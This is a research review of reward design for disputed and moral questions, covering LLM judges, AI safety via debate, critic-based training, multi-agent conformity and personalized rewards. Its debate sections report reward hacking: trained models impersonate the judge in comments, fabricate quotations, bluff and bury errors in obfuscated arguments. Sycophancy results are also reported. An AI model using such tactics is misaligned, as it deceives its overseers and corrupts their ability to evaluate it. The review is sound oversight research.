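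*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses Toulmin's model in this way. A GPT-4o judge scores from 1 to 5 how well a response's reasoning supports its recommendation, and checks whether the response addresses the central trade-offs. The judge's prompt includes an instruction not to reward or penalise the stance a response takes. This is the right instruction, but only a conclusion-swap test can show whether the judge follows it.

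In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues set out a broader taxonomy of 15 dimensions, consisting of overall quality and 14 others in three groups. Logic covers whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient. Rhetoric covers whether the argument persuades its audience, and includes credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement. Dialectic covers whether the argument helps to resolve the issue, for example by answering foreseeable objections.

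Some of these dimensions depend on the audience's opinions. An argument for the coin is less likely to persuade people who already favour the younger patient, however sound it is, so scoring persuasiveness can penalise the argument for its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues ask raters how much a critique should reduce someone's confidence. This avoids some of the difficulty, but raters still have to decide what "should" means.

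### A tournament of moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used Wachsmuth's taxonomy as a reward. They hypothesized that a model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas will also judge them better, so they trained a small Gemma model to win comparisons of argument quality and then tested its moral judgment on other tasks.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted each one and translated it into logical statements for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. A dilemma passed if the situation was compatible with each of two duties separately but not with both. For example, if a child is starving and there is no legal way to get food, a man can steal bread for the child or obey the law, but he can't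 do both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The check removes cases that the model could escape with a clever compromise. It applies only to the logical translation, so a mistake in translating the story can go unnoticed. It also treats both duties as absolute and can't express that one outweighs the other. The hospital dilemma would pass, since the doctors can't both maximise expected years of life and give each patient an equal chance, but Z3 can't determine which duty matters more.

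Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, each instructing the model to resolve it strictly as a Kantian, a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist or a social contract theorist. The model wrote eight answers to each of the 780 prompts. The same model, whose weights kept changing during training, then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, reasoning through the 15 dimensions before naming an overall winner. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

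To turn the results into scores, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_i) + ν × e^(s_j))

Here s_i is the strength of answer i, and ν is a number above 1 that makes ties possible. If ν is 1.5 and two answers are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. An answer's reward is its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. Its advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers. Unlike GRPO, this method does not then divide by the standard deviation, which would magnify small differences.

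This design suits open-ended questions because all eight answers use the same ethical framework, so a judge's bias towards utilitarian over Kantian answers can't make the reward favour utilitarianism. The judge can still favour one verdict within a framework, for example when two Kantian answers disagree about whether to steal the bread.

Before relying on the judge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared it with people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments from an IBM dataset. The judge picked the same argument regardless of which came first in about two-thirds of the pairs, and in those it chose the one people rated higher 78.5% of the time. When people had only a slight preference, it agreed with them 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The IBM arguments are one or two sentences long and were rated by crowd workers, so this test measures agreement with popular opinion about short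 arguments more than the judge's ability to find flaws in long ones.

### Firmer verdicts but no better judgment

Training made the answers sound more certain. The model used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. These changes appeared under all five frameworks, and the reward favoured words of obligation more than any other feature of style. Fewer concessions may be a bad sign on a disputed question, because a good answer often needs to include the drawbacks of its conclusion.

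De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three benchmarks outside its training data. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, and the table includes only the ambiguous scenarios. ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues developed, uses posts from people seeking advice. In MORABLES, the model picks which of five morals fits a fable.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
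|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator whichever person tells the story (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's verdicts were much more stable and its advice was more direct. But it was just as sycophantic, slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of the problem, and worse on the only benchmark with clear right answers. The measured rate of accepting the user's framing depends heavily on the judge. The model graded its own answers for this measure. When a larger Gemma model was the judge, the rate was far higher, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both judges, so the increase is more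 trustworthy than the rates themselves.

A model's verdicts can become more stable without its judgment improving. Suppose that listing an option first makes a model ten percentage points more likely to choose it. If the model is almost evenly split, swapping the options will often change its verdict. If it leans 80 to 20, the swap will seldom change the verdict, even if the model leans towards the worse option. A reward for decisive arguments can make the model lean more strongly towards either option, and either change would improve its score on a test that only swaps the options.

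Checking a user's premises takes a different skill, and little in the reward encouraged it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will learn the easiest way to reach them, which is to start from whatever the prompt says. The training prompts may have encouraged this too. Each one stated the facts, named the two competing values and specified which framework to use, which left little reason to question any of them. People seeking advice about a quarrel usually give only their own side, and a model that has learned to argue forcefully from the facts it is given will do the same with a one-sided account.

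The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. Without any training, they put four example answers in the original model's prompt. With examples chosen to reduce sycophancy or sensitivity to order, the model changed its verdict on only 2.1% of the ambiguous scenarios, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. Yet it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Even arbitrary examples reduced the rate of changed verdicts to 4.3%, so the stability that training produced was fairly easy to obtain. That stability was also limited to giving verdicts. When the trained model judged pairs of IBM arguments, its choice depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

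Two variations of the experiment kept the gain in stability but produced more sycophantic models than the main experiment did. One replaced the scenes from novels with synthetic dilemmas, and the other applied training directly to the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answer.

The researchers trained one small model that judged its own work, and they ran each version of the training only once. No person evaluated the trained model's arguments. The results therefore can't show whether the problem came from self-judgment, from the taxonomy or from rewarding argument quality in general. A judge trained on expert ratings might do better, since it has learned to penalise fluent critiques that refute nothing. But the task would still need to include misleading premises, and the judge would have to reward the model for challenging them.

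A stable verdict is a doubtful goal for open-ended questions. The order of the options shouldn't determine whether a model favours the younger patient or a coin toss. But a model that always chooses the younger patient would pass a test for order effects even if it could no longer argue well for the coin toss.

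## Debate as a source of reward

Debate gives a second model an incentive to look for faults in an argument, including misleading premises, that a judge would otherwise have to find without help. A critic may attack another model's answer, or two models may defend rival answers. A person or a weaker model judges the exchange, and the verdict becomes the reward.

### The game and its central claim

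In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum debate game as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of either point but can easily judge both. The debaters follow one line of objections and replies instead of listing every fact about beaches and weather. If both argue well, the point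 at which one of them runs out of replies is evidence about all the lines they could have taken.

Debate can make very long arguments checkable. Suppose Alice claims, wrongly, that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. The judge doesn't have time to count them, but the rules can require Alice to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use a similar example to argue that, with ideal play, a judge with little computing time could settle a much larger class of problems than it could solve alone.

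The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack. In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise.

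Irving and colleagues also noted that debate might fail because people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. Many decisions also require weighing several considerations together, while a debate follows only one. Following one works when the considerations can simply be added together, as counts of primes can, but the researchers were unsure that it would work in general. Moral dilemmas are a hard case because people often agree on the considerations but disagree about how to weigh them.

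### Errors that neither debater can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

In their simplified example, the question is whether a very large number has any prime factors. The honest debater can prove that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

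Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this example, but they found similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which are false. A judge who checks a few steps will usually find nothing wrong, since if one step in 200 is false, checking ten at random finds it only 5% of the time. Some honest arguments are just as long and fragile, so the judge can't reject an argument for those reasons alone.

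Errors can be hard to find in an essay on a disputed question because its argument may depend on many claims. A case for spending a billion on climate change, for example, may depend on dozens of forecasts. Debate is more trustworthy when the argument is short enough to search for errors or when its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes.

### Mixed results up to 2024

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to the review of this work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

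Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. A 2024 study led by Kenton removed the passage hidden from the judge and found much less consistent gains. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates on QuALITY against copies of themselves, and this training made judges more accurate.

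Debate therefore worked best when the debaters could quote evidence the judge had not seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. An essay on a moral dilemma usually has no passage hidden from the judge, so the less encouraging results are more relevant to it.

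### Training a model against a critic

Few of these studies trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did so in August 2026 to test whether a critic reduces reward hacking. They used competition mathematics so that they could measure accuracy with an answer key, which they did not use in the reward.

A model called Alice writes a solution, and a critic called Bob reads it and argues that it is wrong. A judge model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the share against her. Alice and Bob are the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different prompts, and it is trained on both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer and more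 capable one.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a small gain of two points. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

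When trained against the judge alone, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

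### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a limit on length, the judge favoured wordy arguments, so Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

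The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a word limit, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. This would probably be a bigger problem for moral arguments, where a critic may first have to set out a premise the essay left unstated.

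Even short critiques were not very honest. Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over ambiguous wording and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict. When one version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, he still learned to attack them because his reward was 1 − r. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but she also began using bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict.

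Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried by this, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Their view is reasonable if bad critiques only lower Alice's reward at random. Bad critiques are a bigger problem if they succeed more often against some conclusions than others. A judge with a slight preference for utilitarian answers might accept Bob's bluffs mainly when he attacks other answers, and Alice would then learn to avoid those answers.

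### What the critic has to add

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge label answers correctly, but they did not train any model on the labels. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so the exchange was less adversarial than the one between Alice and Bob.

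Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, in three of the five pairs of critic and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also started to summarise the critic instead of testing the solution, and the share of its correct verdicts that included its own checking fell from 61–82% without a critic to 16–53% with one.

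Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges improved mostly at rejecting wrong answers, which is more useful for training than accepting right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning.

The condition is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs, and an update in June weakened it somewhat. The update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and examined what happened when the critic was wrong. For one of the stronger pairs, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping".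 In another pair, the judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, where it hears only one side, but it scored 0.750 when it read only the solution. Debate appeared to help only because consultancy had made the judge worse.

To study training with fewer resources, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique in 2026. They imitated training by picking the solutions that the judge scored highest, and imitated a stronger critic by picking the critiques that lowered those scores most. On programming problems, picking the judge's highest-scored solutions without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but picking the best critiques gave no clear further gain. Rebuttals improved results on programming and visual puzzles but made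 them worse on formal proofs.

This seems to conflict with preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions applies little pressure compared with thousands of training updates, which give a model time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 problems in their main analysis, and say their method can't settle whether improving the critic helps.

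### Two defensible answers and one winner

All these experiments used problems with a hidden answer key. When two answers are defensible, a debate that must have a winner treats one of them as a lie. If both debaters argue equally well, any preference the judge has for one conclusion decides the result.

Because the two sides' rewards always add up to 1, two excellent essays earn the same total as two terrible ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could give graded scores, with Alice getting *a* and Bob −*a*, which would discourage reckless bids for a win. But two equally good essays would both get 0, and so would two equally bad ones. A developer who wants both sides to be argued well needs a score that both sides can raise together.

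One possible remedy is to allow draws. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question can't be settled, for example because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early trials of their mathematics experiment, and debate did no better than the judge alone. This is weak evidence about moral questions, because a mathematics problem with a stored answer never deserves a draw. But a draw still wouldn't help someone who has to choose, and a good case for each option would be more useful to them.

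A debater who can choose a side will also tend to choose the one the judge prefers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first established which side each of four models favoured, and kept only questions on which the models' views stayed the same after rewording. Each model then read a description of a judge with the opposite outlook and chose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured. If both debaters did this in training, neither would defend the other side.

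The study also found that models won more often when they defended the side they had originally favoured. Yet when another model compared arguments directly, it rated those that went against the writer's original view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy or determine which measure was right. A developer who used wins as the reward would be relying on the measure that speaking order can affect.

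A different approach is to state the standard by which a debate is judged. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system for questions, such as whether free will exists, on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. The user chooses the adjudicator's system of logic and ethical theory. In the experiments, that choice determined the overall course of the debates. The winning position is therefore the most defensible one under the chosen standard, and everyone can see what that standard was.

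Using their system's scores as a reward could encourage a model to add mediocre arguments. The system multiplies the average strength of a position's n claims by n ÷ (n + 1), which favours positions with more claims. A position with one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, while a position with nine claims of strength 0.6 scores 0.54.

### Three questions for the judge

Much depends on what the judge has to decide. Suppose a teacher finds that a student copied one paragraph of an essay without credit. The school lets the teacher either file a report, which would cost the student a scholarship, or privately give the essay a zero.

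A debater with a sound case for a report argues that classmates who did their own work deserve to see the same rules applied to everyone, and admits that the penalty is heavy. A debater with a sound case for a private penalty argues that losing a scholarship is out of proportion to one paragraph, and admits that classmates may find this unfair. In the flawed cases, the debater for a report claims that the student would keep the scholarship, and the debater for a private penalty claims that the student credited the source. The table assumes a judge who leans towards a report by six votes to two.

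| Answer | Which conclusion is right? | Is there a material flaw? | Which objections remain unanswered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, report | 0.75 | No | Would a zero be enough to protect classmates? |
| Sound, private penalty | 0.25 | No | What happens when the next student copies? |
| Flawed, report | 0.75 | Yes | The student would lose the scholarship |
| Flawed, private penalty | 0.25 | Yes | The student gave no credit |

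Asking a judge which conclusion is right rewards debaters for agreeing with the judge's opinion, although a good judge would penalize false claims to some extent. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that judges decide which answer is better, because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. This change helps with vague language, but each debate still has one winner.

If the judge is asked whether each answer has material flaws, two sound answers can both pass and two flawed ones can both fail. This question also suits a setup where one critic attacks one answer, and it may be easier to answer. Kenton and colleagues had their judge decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. They point out that a judge who spots an error in the working may still have to solve the whole problem, because the answer could be right anyway. A judge asked only about flaws could stop after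 finding the error.

The instructions would have to define a "material" flaw. Otherwise, a critic could complain that the case for making a report shows no mercy, and a judge who favours mercy might call that a material flaw. The definition could cover false statements, steps that do not follow, and missing replies to objections that the answer's own supporters would take seriously. Asking whether an answer has a material flaw also becomes uninformative once most answers pass, because the scores GRPO compares then either do not differ or differ only by noise.

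The judge can give a finer score than a yes-or-no verdict by asking which objections remain unanswered. It could estimate how much each one should reduce a supporter's confidence, much as experts do when they rate critiques, and subtract the total from 1. If the two sound answers each lose 0.1 to objections, and the flawed ones lose the same 0.1 plus 0.6 for their false claims, the sound answers score 0.9 and the flawed ones 0.3. The model with the sound case for a report therefore still has something to improve.

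A model could exploit this question in two ways. Answers that commit to nothing would again do well, so the rules would need to require a definite recommendation. A critic could also list 20 trivial complaints, so it should have to choose its best two or three. RLAC's critic names only one. It seems best to use the question about flaws to reject answers with serious errors and the question about objections to score the rest.

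The critic would still get more reward whenever the judge wrongly upheld an objection. Developers could run a conclusion-swap test on the critic, checking whether it succeeds about equally often against equally good answers on both sides. They should also compare the judge's scores with and without the critique, since a critic could add a bias that the judge alone did not have.

Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works on disputed questions. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without a verifiable answer the most critical open question, and expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive or flattering arguments in such tasks. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but they did not test this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose replacing the answer key with a more powerful model, which could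 catch errors that the training judge misses. But on a question like whether the teacher should file the report, that model's verdict would still be an opinion.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

Some experiments have used controversial claims and judges who already had views about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. It compared debate with consultancy and found that debate helped people assess the claims.

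Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a correct general belief about a development and half with a mistaken one. Someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably misjudge claims about how governments regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and 507 people took part across all the experiments.

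Asked which of two statements was true, people chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy brought no improvement. The gain from debate is real, but it leaves people not far above the 50% they could reach by guessing. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. This inconsistency is a problem for training, which usually relies on AI judges because people are too slow and expensive.

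People disagree about these claims, but each has one correct answer. Supersonic airliners did exist, so a judge who comes to believe it has improved. The researchers can count each change of mind as progress or a setback because a fact-checker has already labeled the claim true or false. There is no such label for whether the teacher should file a report, and a debate that persuades someone that she should might have done so through a good argument or a manipulative one.

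For disputed values, a better test would look at how judges score each case rather than which one they choose. Developers could recruit some judges who favour reporting the student and others who favour a private penalty, and have both groups score the same exchanges. A useful critique should bring the two groups closer to agreement on whether each case answers its objections, even if nobody changes their mind about the student.

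### When debating models agree

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for a different method, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. There is often no judge and no penalty for agreeing. The group's final answer may look well tested enough to use as a reward when there is no answer key, because several models reached it after discussion.

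Discussion alone doesn't make a group more accurate. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof about models that mix the answers they see, with no special ability to recognise the right one. If two of five models are right and each then copies the answer of one of the five at random, on average two will still be right. If the group becomes unanimous, its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Zhao and colleagues show that debate can beat a simple vote when at least one model proposes the correct answer and the others can recognise the evidence for it. In their tests, one small model gained nothing from discussion, while a newer one did better with discussion than with voting.

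Models often give way to peer pressure. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) simulated quiz contests in which a model sees other players' answers before giving its own. The models typically lost more correct answers by following others than they gained from being corrected. Reinforcement learning on correct final answers produced the best overall accuracy but made the models less robust to social influence than before training. In the contests, other players counted as reliable if they had agreed with the model in earlier rounds, whether or not they had been right.

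Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, call this blind conformity, in which models in the minority abandon their own reasoning to match the majority. Sharing only the answers that models are confident about can make conformity worse, because models are often confident when they are wrong. As a remedy, they train a controller that decides which answers each model reads. The controller learns from whether the final answer is correct, so training it would require an answer key.

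Judges can also conform. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, panels of similar AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. A lone correct judge switched to the wrong answer more often than a lone incorrect judge switched to the right one, even when the correct judge had been more confident. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. Among people, the most accurate method was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

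Conformity is harder to notice on a disputed question because there is no answer key to show that something went wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of recommending a report each time it considers the teacher's dilemma. If five copies answer independently and vote, the majority will recommend a report 84% of the time. The vote makes the recommendation look firmer without adding any new argument, and the effect will probably be stronger if the copies read each other's answers first. A reward for matching the group would train the model to argue for the report nearly every time.

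Developers can reduce conformity in debates by recording each model's answer before any discussion and asking models that change their answers to name the argument that persuaded them. This helps distinguish a model that switched because a critic pointed out a relevant fact, such as a lost scholarship, from one that switched only because four others disagreed, which adds a vote but no evidence. Even when models give good reasons, unanimity is the wrong target for a question with two defensible answers, because the group can reach it only by dropping one of them.

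## Rewards that keep several perspectives apart

Developers can avoid pooling everyone's judgments into one score by using a separate reward model for each person, rewarding a single answer for covering several views, or rewarding a group of sampled answers for being both good and different from one another.

### A reward model for one person

Blair and colleagues built a system that learns what one person means by a value such as respect. The person looks at a few contrasting examples of behaviour and explains why each is or isn't respectful. A language model then guesses which features they are relying on and suggests others, and the person says which of these matter. Finally, the system asks about the example whose label is least certain:

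uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

The two probabilities come from the language model. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and if they are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.1. The finished reward model is a language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) with the whole conversation in its prompt. It returns 1 if the behaviour is more likely respectful than not, and 0 otherwise.

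In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game treated its neighbours with respect. Together they relied on 12 features, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. On new scenarios, the personal reward models matched the participants' labels with a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels reached 48%, no better than guessing.

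Nine other people judged dilemmas about a self-driving car. The dialogue again helped, raising accuracy from 53% to 65%, but a network trained on everyone's pooled labels reached 77%. That network had 30 labels from each person, while each personal reward model had only six examples. These participants also agreed with one another more than the players of the farming game did. Separate reward models therefore seem most useful when people apply different standards and can supply only a few examples.

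Both studies were small, recruited participants from one university, and scored simulated behaviour instead of written answers. Some participants also changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. That may be useful reflection, as Blair and colleagues intended, but suggesting the same features to everyone could also make participants' reward models more alike.

### When a personal reward becomes flattery

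A personal reward model doesn't have to fit a majority's preferences, but it can still reward a conclusion instead of the reasoning behind it. If a user's dialogue shows that she favours tossing a coin in the hospital dilemma, a reward model that predicts her verdicts might treat the coin as the correct answer and give 1 to every essay for it, including the one that falsely claims the coin saves just as many years.

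Research on chatbots that adapt to their users suggests that this is a real risk. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that adding a matching user profile to the prompt made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. In a separate experiment, rubrics described kindness as validating people, deferring to them or correcting them less, and GRPO amplified those habits. The users were synthetic, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, and suggests that models often personalise their answers by mirroring the user.

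Users may also hear less about other views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks a crowd's written opinions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) therefore recommends testing models again after the user pushes back, and rewarding them for changing position only if the user has offered new evidence or a new argument.

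It would be safer to let the user choose the perspective but not the standard of reasoning. The dialogue could establish how much weight she gives to years of life and to equal chances. A separate verifier with no information about her would check the arithmetic, the inferences and the reply to the strongest objection.

Developers can also tie the reward to a named perspective instead of a person. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason from several roles in turn. The training questions included opinion surveys with a different correct answer for each role. They rewarded accuracy and added a bonus for variety in wording and structure. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised accuracy on the surveys from 47.2% to 49.1% but lowered it on moral questions from 69.5% to 66.8%. Having a separate correct answer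 for each role prevents one group's answer from overriding another's, but within a role, a careless argument earns as much credit for accuracy as a careful one that reaches the same answer.

Such a reward also needs evidence of what people in the role think. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can respond strongly to a label without representing the group any better. Suppose 30% of a religious group favours rationing health care by age. A model that favours it 60% of the time by default, but never when asked to answer as a member of the group, has replaced a general bias that was 30 points too high with a stereotype that is 30 points too low.

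### Rewarding one answer for covering several views

Fu and colleagues instead train a model to give several reasonable views in one answer. The model lists perspectives, one sentence each, and then writes a summary for the reader. The rewards for coverage and uniqueness depend only on the list, which a similarity model compares with reference perspectives for the same question.

Suppose the reference list for the hospital dilemma has three views: save the most years of life, give both patients an equal chance, and treat whoever arrived first. An answer states the first two but repeats one of them in different words. The similarity scores here are invented.

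| Sentence in the answer | Most years | Equal chance | First come |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bed should go where it saves the most years | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Doctors should pick the patient with more life ahead | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Both have an equal claim, so toss a coin | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.70, all three sentences match something. A verifier that counted matched sentences would score the answer three out of three, even though it never mentions treating whoever arrived first.

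Fu and colleagues match sentences and references one to one. They accept the most similar pair (0.91) and remove both members, then repeat this with the next pair (0.88). The sentence about having more life ahead can then match only "first come", and their similarity of 0.50 is below the threshold, so coverage is two out of three. One-to-one matching also stops a vague sentence, such as "every patient's life matters", from covering several references. To reduce false matches further, they mask words that the sentences repeat from the question.

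Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, in steps of 0.3. Uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that are distinct, earns up to 0.3. The table leaves out a smaller reward for correct formatting.

| Answer | Counting matched sentences | Matching one to one |
|---|---|---|
| Two views, each stated once | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| Two views, one stated twice | 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 |

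If the verifier counts sentences, repeating a view raises the reward, even with the uniqueness reward in place. With one-to-one matching, repeating a view lowers the reward by 0.2 points. To compare training with and without the matching, a separate model estimated how far each answer expressed the reference views. On questions with five references, a small Qwen model scored 54.6 out of 100 after training with one-to-one matching and 39.4 after training without it. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, coverage hardly changed but the answers kept getting longer. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the score to 43.7.

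### What the coverage results show

Across all the test questions, the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 when only prompted for several perspectives and 46.7 after training. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with such a prompt. But the test references came from the same dataset as the training references, so the trained models had learned the kinds of view in that dataset and their wording.

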